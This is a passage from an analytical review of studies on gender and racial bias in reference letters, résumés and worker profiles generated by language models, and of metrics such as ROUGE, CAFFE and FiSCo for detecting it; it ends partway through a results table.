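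The invented sentences in women's letters were less agentic than the full letters, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹² for ChatGPT, and the paper concludes that invention amplifies the bias. The results for men undermine that conclusion. The one-sided test for men checked whether their invented sentences were more agentic, and the p-value was 1.00. In such a test, a value near 0.5 means no difference, and a value near 1 means a clear difference in the opposite direction. So the invented sentences for men were less agentic than their full letters too. Invention also shifted positivity and formality the same way for men and women in both models. ChatGPT seems to have padded everyone's letter with general praise, which was more positive and less agentic than the facts. To show amplification, the researchers would have had to compare the size of the shift for each gender.

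The method is valuable because it comes close to automatically measuring how well the record supports a letter. But it is strict, and counts "a joy to work with" as invented just as it would a false award, even though a referee could reasonably add that opinion. Wan and colleagues compared the style of the invented sentences, not their number. Counting the false achievements in each group's letters would be a better measure of quality.

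### The LABE benchmark

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, extended this work to race with a benchmark called Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE). Each prompt states the person's race and gender, as in a request for a letter for Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef. The 5,400 prompts use forty names, five for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Combining the names with twelve occupations and five ages gives 2,400 prompts for letters and 2,400 for biographies. Combining them with fifteen university departments gives the other 600, for reviews of professors. Recruiters seldom write "Black female" in a prompt, and the label may lead a model to treat race as relevant. The results therefore show how models respond to explicit labels, and they may overstate the effect of a name on a résumé.

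To build a better classifier, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT write agentic and communal versions of sentences from Wikipedia biographies. In their example, the agentic candidate is "in charge of people and projects" and the communal one is "a part of" teams and projects. Two people relabelled the sentences, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 3,724. The classifier they trained on this collection labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 66.49% for the classifier from the 2023 study and 46.65% for matching words against a list.

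That last figure is misleading as a measure of word lists. Of the 373 test sentences, 174 were communal, which is the same 46.65%, and the other scores reported for word matching also fit a method that called every sentence communal. It seems that the lists matched almost nothing and a default answer decided the result. Word lists can't sort single sentences of this kind, but they may still work for averages over hundreds of letters, which is how psychologists use them.

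The 91.69% is also something of a best case, because ChatGPT wrote the test sentences to be clearly agentic or clearly communal. Real letters contain many neutral sentences, such as "She joined the department in 2015", which the classifier must still label as one or the other.

LABE's basic measure is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. In ChatGPT's letters, this gap averaged 15.85 for men and 6.52 for women. LABE reports the variance of the gaps across groups as the level of bias, which here is about 44. That score sounds more dramatic than the underlying difference. In the letters, 57.9% of sentences about men and 53.3% of those about women were agentic, a difference of less than one sentence in a letter of fifteen. Because variance squares differences, doubling the distance between the gaps quadruples the score. Variance also doesn't show which group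 fares worse.

The plain percentages of agentic sentences are easier to read. For letters, they were as follows.

| Letters about | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| White women | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |
| Black men | 56.7 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Black women | 52.3 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Hispanic men | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Hispanic women | 53.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
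| Asian men | 57.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Asian women | 52.6 | 48.5 | 57.0 |

Men had a higher figure than women within every racial group and for every model, and White men had the highest. Black women had the lowest for ChatGPT and Llama3, and Hispanic women had the lowest for Mistral. In the biographies, Asian men ranked above White men for both ChatGPT and Llama3, so the phrase "White men lead" in the paper's title fits the letters better than the other texts.

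Wan and Chang stress that bias was greatest at the intersection of race and gender. That is true of the totals, but the table doesn't show an extra penalty for being both Black and a woman. In ChatGPT's letters, White women were 4.8 percentage points below White men, and Black men were 3.1 points below. These differences add up to 7.9 points, slightly more than the 7.5 points between Black women and White men. For Mistral and Llama3, the actual difference was also smaller than the sum. Black women are near the bottom because both differences apply to them, so a developer who removed each one separately would remove most of the combined difference.

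The paper's claim that models are more biased than human writers needs a similar correction. The claim holds for professor reviews, where the gender difference in the gap was 1.86 points in student reviews and between 6.57 and 11.51 in the models' versions. For biographies, the human figure was 10.12, and two of the three models were below it. Wan and Chang found no large public collection of human-written letters, so they compared the models' letters with model-written letters from the 2023 study instead.

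With the new classifier, the letters based on biographies were 57.5% agentic for men and 55.2% for women. This 2.3-point difference is about half of what ChatGPT produced from LABE's bare descriptions. The two sets of letters differ in other ways, including the explicit mention of race, but the result is consistent with a model relying less on stereotypes when it has facts to report. If so, an employer who supplies a full résumé would see less bias than LABE's results suggest.

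### Telling the model to be fair

Wan and Chang also repeated the experiment, ending each prompt with a sentence requesting no gender or racial bias in language agency. The table shows the effect on LABE's overall bias score, which covers all three kinds of text, and on the percentage of agentic sentences in the letters for two of the groups.

| Model | Overall bias score | Letters about White men | Letters about Black women |
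|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.40 → 35.50 | 59.9 → 54.1 | 52.3 → 52.7 |
| Mistral | 45.81 → 57.06 | 54.6 → 59.0 | 47.4 → 48.1 |
| Llama3 | 56.81 → 34.02 | 62.9 → 69.9 | 52.7 → 65.9 |

The instruction lowered the bias score for Llama3, raised it for Mistral and barely changed it for ChatGPT. Llama3 wrote more agentically about both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Mistral wrote more agentically mainly about White men. ChatGPT narrowed the gap by making the letters for White men less agentic, which satisfies score parity without helping anyone.

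ChatGPT's overall score stayed steady because large shifts cancelled out. In its letters, the variance between men and women fell from 43.56 to 3.15, but the variance between racial groups rose from 8.02 to 51.36, largely because the letters for Asian people became much less agentic. In its reviews of White professors, the instruction reversed the gender difference, making women's reviews more agentic than men's. The instruction's wording may be partly responsible, since "language agency" is a researchers' term that a model could easily misinterpret. A request to mention each of the candidate's three main results would be harder to misinterpret, and an employer could check whether the model had followed it.

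### Results that depend on the prompt

Wan's two studies kept the wording of their prompts nearly constant. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) varied it in *What's in a Name?*, and the pattern held only in part. They registered their predictions in advance and collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5, typing each request into a fresh session. The prompts gave a name and no other sign of gender. For most of the study, they used 100 historically male and 100 historically female names with six prompts. These asked for letters for a research position, a career award or an award for kind colleagues, each in a short and a long version.

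Letters for female names contained more words about other people, such as "family" and "friend", in five of the six prompts. In four of the six, they contained more communal language or other wording that guides for referees advise against. These results fit the research on human letters. Agentic language did not follow the predicted pattern. Women's letters contained less of it than men's on the short prompts for the two awards, but more on the long versions of the same prompts. The two research prompts showed no difference. With the longest request for a letter about a kind and hardworking colleague, 24 of the 28 language measures differed by gender, but only 10 of them in the predicted direction.

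Kaplan and colleagues also generated 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James with the short prompt for the career award. Mary's letters had more communal and more agentic language than James's. With the same prompt, the comparison of 100 names for each gender had found less agentic language for women, so testing only Mary and James would have led to the opposite conclusion about agentic language. Mary's letters also varied more in how agentic they were, so a referee who asked for a single letter would have got a less predictable result for her than for James.

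This is a serious problem for studies that use one name per gender. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write student evaluations of two invented lecturers, Mary Woods and John Woods, in six subjects. GPT-4 used more words about support and approachability for Mary and more words about entertainment for John. Huang relates this to communal and agentic behaviour, but an entertaining lecturer isn't obviously an agentic one, and given Kaplan's result, other pairs of names might not show the same difference.

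Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, found a more consistent pattern in a related kind of text, the answers that applicants prepare for interviews. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude a popular name, a pronoun and one of 60 jobs, and asked for answers to five common questions, such as "Why should we hire you?" Answers for men were longer and had more words about power, achievement and risk, while answers for women had more words about emotion and other people. These differences ran in much the same direction across models and questions. That included the question about the applicant's weaknesses, perhaps because almost 98% of the sampled answers to it described a strength.

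Part of this consistency may come from the design, because every request followed one template, whereas Kaplan and colleagues varied the request. Unlike letters, the answers are also written in the applicant's voice. A woman who rehearsed with one of these models would have been given a slightly different way to present herself than a man would, before any employer had formed an opinion of her.

### Newer models

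The closest thing to a replication on a more recent model found little gender difference in wording. In October 2025, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*) gave ChatGPT-5.0 thirty pairs of prompts. Each prompt described an applicant for training in orthopaedic surgery and the applicant's relationship with the referee, and the prompts in a pair differed only in the name (Hannah or Eric) and the pronouns. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%, so each difference amounts to about a tenth of a word in a 300-word letter.

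Hannah's letters did contain more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. Mao and colleagues describe such differences as systematic, but the evidence for that is thin. They tested about thirty categories at the 5% level, so one or two false positives were likely. Apart from the two control categories of plainly male and female words, no difference would have remained significant under the correction for multiple tests that Kaplan and colleagues used. When Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the name Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now contained more words such as "loyal" and "dependable".

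Their sample size also makes the result less reassuring. Thirty pairs were enough to detect only medium or large effects, of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed a difference like the 0.27 in the first ChatGPT letters.

Two other papers from 2026 had similar results. Keita and colleagues found that the name, honorific and pronouns alone had little effect, although some of their five models were old, including GPT-3.5. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* reports no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words, or in length, in German résumés written by several families of models. Obvious stereotyping of the Kelly and Joseph kind has probably become weaker, at least when the model has a real record to describe. But all three papers count words, so they don't show what LABE's classifier would find in newer letters. There is even less evidence on race,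 because the letter experiments other than LABE tested only gender, and LABE's three models are now old.

### Whether less agentic means worse

All this research rests on the assumption that a less agentic letter harms the candidate, but none of the letter experiments tested this by asking employers to rate the letters. Wan and colleagues relied on earlier studies of human letters, and Mao and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the differences they found matter to people who review applications.

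The measure itself gives some reason for doubt, because LABE classifies every sentence as either agentic or communal, so each communal sentence lowers the agentic share even if it replaces nothing. A letter with six agentic and four communal sentences scores 60%. If the model adds two sentences about the candidate's patience with trainees, the score falls to 50%, although the letter still includes every achievement. Mary's letters had more of both kinds of language than James's, which shows that warmth doesn't always replace achievement. When it does, the problem is the lost achievement, which a count of the achievements mentioned would detect directly.

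The right amount of warmth also depends on the job. Wan and Chang scored human-written biographies from 28 professions and found that about 80% of the sentences about male professors and 75% of those about female professors were agentic, compared with 50% for male nurses and 47% for female nurses. The difference between the two professions is more than six times as large as the difference between men and women within either profession. This doesn't make the nurses' biographies worse, because nursing consists largely of caring for people, and a letter for a nurse that left this out would be a poor one. Similarly, a letter for the kind colleague award would be poorly suited to its purpose if it dwelt on ambition.

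The agentic label also applies to both flattery ("He is a born leader") and evidence ("She cut late deliveries by 18 percent"). A model could therefore close the whole gap by calling every woman a natural leader, without adding any information to the women's letters.

Still, some differences in wording are almost certainly differences in quality. Kaplan and colleagues print passages from two letters for the same early career award. Abigail's praises her integrity, humility and willingness to help others. Nicholas's praises his research abilities and technical skill for leading to "groundbreaking discoveries". If the letters were true, Nicholas's would be more useful to the selection committee for a research award. But the prompt gave the model only a first name and the name of the award, so the model made up both the personal qualities and the discoveries.

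## Experiments in which models invent the résumé or the worker

When models write reference letters from little more than a name, they mix invented facts with vague praise. Researchers who ask for a résumé instead can measure the invented details in months and years, because a résumé needs dates, degrees and employers.

The design isolates what a model associates with a name when it has no record to follow. If a recruiter pastes in Sarah Baker's résumé, the model can copy her seven years of experience. If the recruiter gives only her name and a job title, the model has to make up a number. If its numbers for Sarah consistently differ from those for a candidate named Matthew with the same job title, the difference must come from the names. Bias then appears in invented details, such as a shorter career or a degree from abroad, rather than in tone. Employers usually do have a record, though,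 and these experiments don't show what the model would do with it.

### Résumés from a name alone

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 320 résumés, ten for each of 32 names. The names covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, with four names for each combination. The researchers told the model that the person was applying for a position in the United States and asked for education, skills and up to three jobs with exact dates, but they didn't name an occupation. They then coded every résumé by hand.

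They report that women's résumés had about 16 fewer months of experience than men's (p = 0.022). This is the gap between White women and White men, because the statistical model has separate terms for each combination of race and gender. The general gap between women and men is smaller. Adding up the model's coefficients gives the average experience for all eight groups, in months.

| Names | Men | Women | Difference |
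|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.0 | 49.7 | −16.3 |
| Black | 59.1 | 53.7 | −5.4 |
| Hispanic | 57.2 | 53.3 | −3.9 |
| Asian | 48.3 | 50.4 | +2.1 |

The average gap across the four groups is about six months. White men stand out with the longest careers, while the other seven groups are within a year of each other. With only four names in each group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

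The prompt did not specify an occupation, so the model generated both the career and its length. It assigned most of the engineering and computing jobs to men, especially Asian men, and most of the administrative, business and retail jobs to women. It assigned no engineering jobs to people with Black names. Differences in occupation may therefore explain some of the gap in experience.

The signs of immigrant background are harder to explain away. About 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names listed Spanish, and 45% of those for Asian names mentioned languages, usually Asian ones. Résumés for White and Black names rarely mentioned languages. Fifteen of the 80 résumés for Asian names included work or education in Asia, and three for Hispanic names included both work and education in Mexico. No résumé for a White or Black name included work or education abroad. One Hispanic woman's résumé stated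 that she held a green card. Armstrong and colleagues had deliberately picked names that people were unlikely to associate with immigrants, but the model added foreign backgrounds anyway.

Some of these details can help a candidate. A second language is an advantage in many jobs, and in this respect the invented Hispanic applicants were better qualified than the White ones. But an employer who sees a foreign degree or a note about work permits may expect paperwork, and a real applicant who claimed a language she doesn't speak would be in trouble at the interview.

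The model's default choices outweighed any difference between groups. All 320 people had a bachelor's degree and nothing higher, and 72% of the graduation dates fell between 2018 and 2022. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the internet may contain many sample résumés for people just leaving college.

### Nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations

A larger experiment, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025), specified the occupation and reused the 32 names, 16 female and 16 male. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o mini, write 20 résumés for each name in each of 54 occupations, from bookkeeper to astronaut, for a total of 34,560. They collected about 5,000 more without supplying a name, and in half of these requests they told ChatGPT to state the applicant's gender.

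Every prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience. American résumés don't normally include a date of birth, so asking for one revealed an assumption about age that the other dates would only have implied.

In the résumés ChatGPT generated, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently, and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Compared with the candidates in résumés generated without a name, women were younger and less experienced, and men were older and more experienced. The gap in experience is smaller than the gap in age, so women had less experience mostly because ChatGPT made them younger, not because it made them inexperienced for their age.

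The names might suggest different ages. Guilbeault and colleagues describe them as matched on perceived age, although Armstrong's account of how her team chose them mentions class and immigrant status but not age. The résumés for which ChatGPT itself chose the applicant's name and gender address this concern better, since the men in them were also 1.3 years older than the women.

In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says that writing a résumé involves many small decisions about what a job requires and what a good candidate looks like, and that stereotypes can enter at each one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the finished résumés.

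### How ChatGPT scored its own inventions

The researchers then had ChatGPT score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Scores rose more with age for men than for women, and older men received the highest scores. Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men.

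These effects are very small. On a 100-point scale, each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. For applicants in general, each year added about 0.04 points, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points. These effects might still change the ranking for an employer who interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants, because most scores were close together.

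The reason for the differences in scores is also unclear. Stanford University reports that older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés came from the same initial information as the women's. The prompts were the same, but ChatGPT wrote a separate résumé for each applicant, with its own skills and education, and the analysis held constant only the occupation, the name and the age. The older men may have scored well because of their names or because ChatGPT had given them better careers. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to put a woman's name on a man's finished résumé and score it again.

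### The census and the 459 participants

Guilbeault and colleagues call the age gap a distortion because US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women since 2009. The share of women in an occupation also does not correlate with the median age of its workers. This is good reason to think the model's ages are wrong for the workforce as a whole.

The census comparison is weaker evidence about the 54 occupations, because no census figures give age by gender for each one. Male cardiologists, for example, may well be older than female ones even though men and women in the whole workforce are the same age, and in that case some of ChatGPT's age gap would be accurate. The researchers made their detailed comparison across five broad industries, using pictures from Google Images rather than the résumés. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census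 year examined, but the men were older in the pictures. The census comparison also covers only age, so it doesn't show whether the shorter careers were unrealistic.

A separate experiment tested whether online pictures affect what people believe. The 459 American participants guessed the average age of people in 22 occupations. Before guessing, one group searched Google Images for a picture of someone in each occupation and uploaded it, while the control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Control participants who thought of an occupation as mostly female guessed an average age about 2.2 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. Among participants who uploaded pictures of workers, the gap in guessed age between female and male pictures was about 0.8 years wider.

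The experiment randomly assigned whether participants saw pictures of workers, but participants chose which picture to upload, so whether the worker was a woman was not random. People who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a picture to match. The control group, which saw no pictures of workers, also recommended younger hires for occupations they associated with women, so that finding reflects beliefs they already held. Nobody in the experiment read a ChatGPT résumé, so the experiment gives no evidence that the invented ages would change a recruiter's mind.

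### Workers invented for a given job

Other researchers start from the job and let the model invent the person. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, each with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles for each occupation, and DeepSeek wrote 1,000. They compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

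They measured the variety within each occupation with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of workers in group i. With two genders, H is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 if the split is even. An occupation with 36% women has an entropy of 0.94. The average for the real workforce was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for Gemini and between 0.15 and 0.30 for the other three. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every single worker the same gender.

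The models usually exaggerate the real gender imbalance, so a mostly male occupation becomes entirely male. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real majority, and in 20 of those it made women the majority. Women make up 23% of American chefs but between 59% and 100% of the invented ones, depending on the model. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, while the real figure is 20%.

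Whether the models produce too many or too few women overall depends on the calculation. Women's average share across the occupations was slightly too high. In an occupation with the median share of women, separate analyses of each model put GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek 7 to 11 percentage points above the real share and Gemini 8 points below it. The analysis that pools all four models puts women's share 6 points too low. The evidence for a lack of variety within occupations is much stronger than the evidence that the models produce too many or too few women overall.

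The differences by race were larger. Averaged over models and occupations, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low, while the Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. Almost all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic. Black workers were nearly absent from many occupations, although GPT-4 still generated Black security guards and bus drivers.

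Part of the White shortfall comes from how the BLS counts. It treats Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so it counts a White Hispanic worker in both totals, whereas the models almost always gave each person one label. If 80 of 100 real workers are White and 15 of those are also Hispanic, a model that reproduced all 100 but labelled those 15 only as Hispanic would seem to be missing 15 White workers. The four average differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, which gives a rough idea of the overlap. Even if all 11 points came out of the White figure, a shortfall of about 20 points would remain, and the double counting doesn't explain why Black workers disappear.

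The models exaggerated differences in who does which job but removed most of the pay gap between men and women in the same occupation. In occupations with usable figures, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but the median gap was zero in three models' output and $750 in Gemini's.

### Where the extra women come from

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested how that later training affects the workers a model invents. The study used a small version of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Each copy wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, sometimes with a stated gender and sometimes without.

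When the prompt left gender open, each later stage made a female character more likely. By the final stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the original model, which would raise a 50% share of women to about 76%. Women were overrepresented relative to 2025 BLS figures in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The researchers chose some of the 15 occupations because the original model already overrepresented women in them, but it also did so in nearly all of the 84 occupations they chose from.

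The cause is unclear. The examples used for the first of the later stages had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this small surplus can't account for the shift.

The model wrote about women more often but not as well as it wrote about men, because its stories about women were more alike. When the prompt stated the gender, later training stages made the stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first of these stages and not statistically significant after the others.

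### What should the invented people match?

Van der Linden and colleagues treat the BLS figures as a description of the workforce, not an ideal, since past discrimination helped to produce them. Another target may be better for some purposes. A company that invents 100 software developers to plan a product may want 20 of them to be women, to match its real customers, while a publisher that needs examples for a careers guide may prefer 50 women.

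Giving every name the same experience is a different kind of target because it concerns what each résumé says, not how many women there are, so a model could meet it with 20 women, 50 or 99. It can also conflict with realism. If women in some occupation have shorter careers on average, a realistic set of résumés will give them fewer years of experience. Guilbeault's study criticizes the ages on both grounds, that they don't fit the census and that they differ by gender. If the census had shown working women to be 1.6 years younger than working men, only the second criticism would remain.

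Neither target for shares can apply to a justification for one person. Sarah is already a woman with a particular career, and the proportion of women in logistics doesn't affect how a model should describe her. Giving every name the same experience is more relevant because it applies invariance to a single fact, but a model that gave everyone ten years would pass even though Sarah has seven. Her text should be judged by whether the record supports it. By that standard, an extra year for Matthew and a missing year for Sarah are both errors.

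The invented résumés still suggest that models could introduce bias when a real record has gaps. If Sarah's résumé gave no dates, a model might call her "early-career" and call Matthew "seasoned", and an employer could mistake either word for a fact. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* comes closest to testing this. It gave models 30 real but anonymous job-seeker profiles, each under 40 German and Turkish names, and told them to make realistic assumptions where details were missing. Every applicant's age was set at 40, so the models could not make the assumptions about age that Guilbeault's team had measured. After the names were deleted and gendered job titles neutralised, a simple classifier could still reliably tell the men's résumés from the women's by small differences in word choice. It was much less successful at telling résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish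 ones. However, the classifier worked from individual words, so the result doesn't show whether the models had filled the gaps with better careers for men.

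## Automatic methods for comparing generated texts

Counting agentic words can show that letters for women differ from letters for men on average, but not that Sarah's letter leaves out the delivery figure that Matthew's includes. To find such differences, researchers use software that compares whole texts by shared words, subject, tone or individual claims. These methods can give very different results for the same two texts.

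Bouchard's framework for choosing among these methods starts with the task. If a model writes prose, testers should always check it for abuse and stereotypes. If the prompts also mention a protected attribute such as gender, and everyone ought to get the same text regardless, testers should compare the outputs for matched pairs of prompts. Career advice should be the same for everyone, but medical advice may need to differ. A résumé summariser that sees names and pronouns needs all these checks. If the employer also uses the model to accept or reject applicants, Bouchard adds measures such as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates.

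### Shared words

ROUGE and BLEU are older measures from research on automatic summaries and translation. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words and the texts have n₁ and n₂ words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ = L/n₁ and r₂ = L/n₂

Bouchard's paired version averages this score over all matched pairs. He advises testers to mask words such as "he" and "she" first, because differences that nobody objects to would otherwise lower the score.

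Text A, the accurate description of Sarah, has 22 words. Suppose Text B repeats it word for word for Matthew and adds "He is a born leader", for a total of 27 words. With names and pronouns masked, L is 22 and the score is 0.90. The score falls to 0.82 without masking. BLEU counts shared runs of one to four words and penalises a difference in length. Bouchard calculates it in both directions and keeps the lower figure, which is about 0.80 here.

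These scores measure harm poorly. Adding "helped" before "cut late deliveries" takes the credit away from Sarah, but ROUGE-L between the old and new versions of Text A is still 0.98. Reordering the same facts harms nobody, but can lower ROUGE-L to 0.36.

### Subject and tone

Embedding measures are less sensitive to word order. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, V₁ and V₂, point in the same direction:

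cos = (V₁ · V₂) / (‖V₁‖ ‖V₂‖)

A value of 1 means exactly the same direction. This deals well with paraphrase, but a text's general subject can outweigh the one detail that matters. Xu and colleagues give the example of two sentences about engineers who want to improve their qualifications. The woman plans a master's degree in computer science and the man one in engineering management. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match individual words, rates the sentences 0.95 similar, although one plan leads towards more technical work and the other towards management. (It isn't a perfect example, because the woman is a software engineer and the man a mechanical engineer.)

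Sentiment measures ignore content and compare only how positive the texts are. Bouchard's version uses a classifier that gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and calculates

average over τ of |P(score₁ > τ) − P(score₂ > τ)|

where τ is a cut-off that takes every value from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are the shares of each group's texts that score above it. The result is 0 if the two groups' scores have the same distribution.

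In Bouchard's tests, GPT-4o's answers to open-ended prompts about men and women had a sentiment difference of 0.000, but their average ROUGE-L was only 0.29. The sentiment classifier scored nearly all of the answers close to 1, which left little room for a difference. Reference letters would probably present the same problem, since almost all of them are positive. "Warm and dependable" and "decisive" are both praise, so a sentiment score is unlikely to separate Sarah's description from Matthew's. Classifiers can also be biased themselves. Bouchard notes that abusive-language classifiers too often flag harmless text that mentions minority groups.

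None of these paired measures, as Bouchard defines them, accounts for variation between runs of the same prompt. GPT-4o's summaries of conversations had an average ROUGE-L of 0.59 between the male and female versions, but that figure means little without the score for two summaries of the same version. Bouchard could have calculated that score, because he collected 25 outputs for each of these prompts.

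### Pass or fail at a threshold

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) describes CAFFE, a system that uses a similarity score as a software test. A tester specifies the prompt's purpose, any earlier conversation, the settings of the model being tested and a minimum similarity. GPT-4o mini then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the social group, starting from a collection of 1,508 known stereotypes. The model being tested fails if its answers to a pair are less similar than the minimum.

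Automatic comparison makes a test easy to document and repeat, but the result depends heavily on the measure. Parziale and colleagues tried three measures on 10,858 pairs of texts, each time requiring a similarity score of at least 0.9 to pass. With latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by which words tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests, Mistral 89% and Llama 2 93%. With the cosine similarity of embeddings, every model failed fewer than 10%.

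They chose latent semantic analysis because it detected the most "fairness bugs". But they had no independent evidence of which pairs of answers were unfair, and by this criterion the best measure would rate every pair as completely different. They also don't describe comparing the differences within pairs to the differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Some of the paired answers should probably differ. For example, one prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its partner asks the same about straight men.

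The minimum similarity of 0.9 comes from a convention in fairness research of accepting a deviation of 0.1 from perfect equality. That convention doesn't transfer easily to similarity scores, because 0.1 on one measure isn't equivalent to 0.1 on another. In a later test with questions, GPT-4o mini failed 71% of the time at 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so it would have passed more than half of the tests at 0.8. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is unfair, and they leave the final judgement to the tester.

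A more modest use of these scores is to filter texts before people rate them. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had a model rewrite online comments to remove references to a religion or other identity. They discarded rewrites that scored 0.5 or less on BLEU or BERTScore, then asked people to rate the rest. Of the four qualities the raters judged, similarity of meaning was the hardest to define.

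### Comparing claims with FiSCo

FiSCo, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, compares what the texts claim. A language model first splits each text into separate claims. It then checks every claim against the other text and labels it as entailed (the other text supports it), contradicted or neutral. If E, C and N are the numbers of claims with each label, counted in both directions, the similarity of the two texts is

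S = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

By default, α is 1 and the other two weights are 0, so S is the share of claims that the other text supports.

All three of Text A's claims follow from Text B, and all four of Text B's claims except "born leader" follow from Text A. Six of the seven claims are therefore matched, so S is 6/7, or about 0.86. S would be the same if Text B's fourth claim were about the training scheme, which the résumé supports. If both texts called the candidate a born leader, S would be 1. S therefore measures whether the texts agree, not whether the record supports them. The default weights also penalize a contradiction no more than an omission, even though Xu and colleagues particularly wanted to find contradictions.

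FiSCo then uses Welch's t-test to account for run-to-run variation. With k texts for each group, there are k² pairs that combine a text for a woman with one for a man, and k(k − 1) pairs within the two groups. The test compares the average similarity of these two kinds of pair. Wan and colleagues used the same statistic for ChatGPT's letters, but they compared scores for single letters rather than similarity scores for pairs of texts. FiSCo subtracts the average within groups from the average between them, so a clearly negative t means texts for different groups are less alike than texts for the same group. If the p-value is below 0.05, FiSCo classifies the model as biased on that prompt.

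### Why a significant result may be small

Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between groups and 0.80 within them, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. With three texts per group, there are nine pairs between groups and six within them, so

t = −0.10 / √(0.01/9 + 0.01/6) ≈ −1.9

which is not significant. With ten texts per group, there are 100 and 90 pairs, and t is about −6.9, which is overwhelmingly significant. The texts differ by the same amount in both cases. With thirty texts per group, even a difference between 0.79 and 0.80 would be significant. A tester therefore has to report the difference in similarity along with the p-value.

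The p-values are also too small, because the test treats all pairs as independent. Ten texts per group make 190 pairs from only 20 texts, and each text belongs to 19 pairs, so one odd text can lower 19 scores at once. A permutation test avoids this problem by randomly reassigning the 20 texts to two groups many times and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. It is also less likely to overstate the evidence from small samples. Six texts can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can never be below 0.1.

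Xu and colleagues' validation shows how serious this may be. GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for the same persona and a third set for a different one. FiSCo correctly judged the two same-persona sets to be alike in only 63 to 67% of cases, whereas a sound test at the 5% level would have done so in about 95%. It also missed about a quarter of the differences between personas, even though the personas were often far apart, such as a recent graduate and a middle-aged worker with over ten years of experience. Its overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 67% for the paired BLEU score.

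The evidence for FiSCo's similarity score is better. In 383 comparisons, professional annotators read a reference text and decided which of two others was closer to it in meaning. FiSCo's score agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 76% for BERTScore and 61% for a simple count of shared words. The task was hard for people too. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.395, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

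### FiSCo's results by model

The prompts in the FiSCo dataset either ask for personal advice or ask the model to describe someone at work. One prompt states that a named person is applying to be a police officer and asks for their qualifications and likely success. It gives no background, so the model has to invent one. In a sample answer, Abigail, who is 28, has a degree in criminal justice and five years' experience as a security guard. As with the invented résumés, the results mainly reflect what models associate with a name.

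The table shows the percentage of prompts for which FiSCo found a significant difference.

| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 10 |
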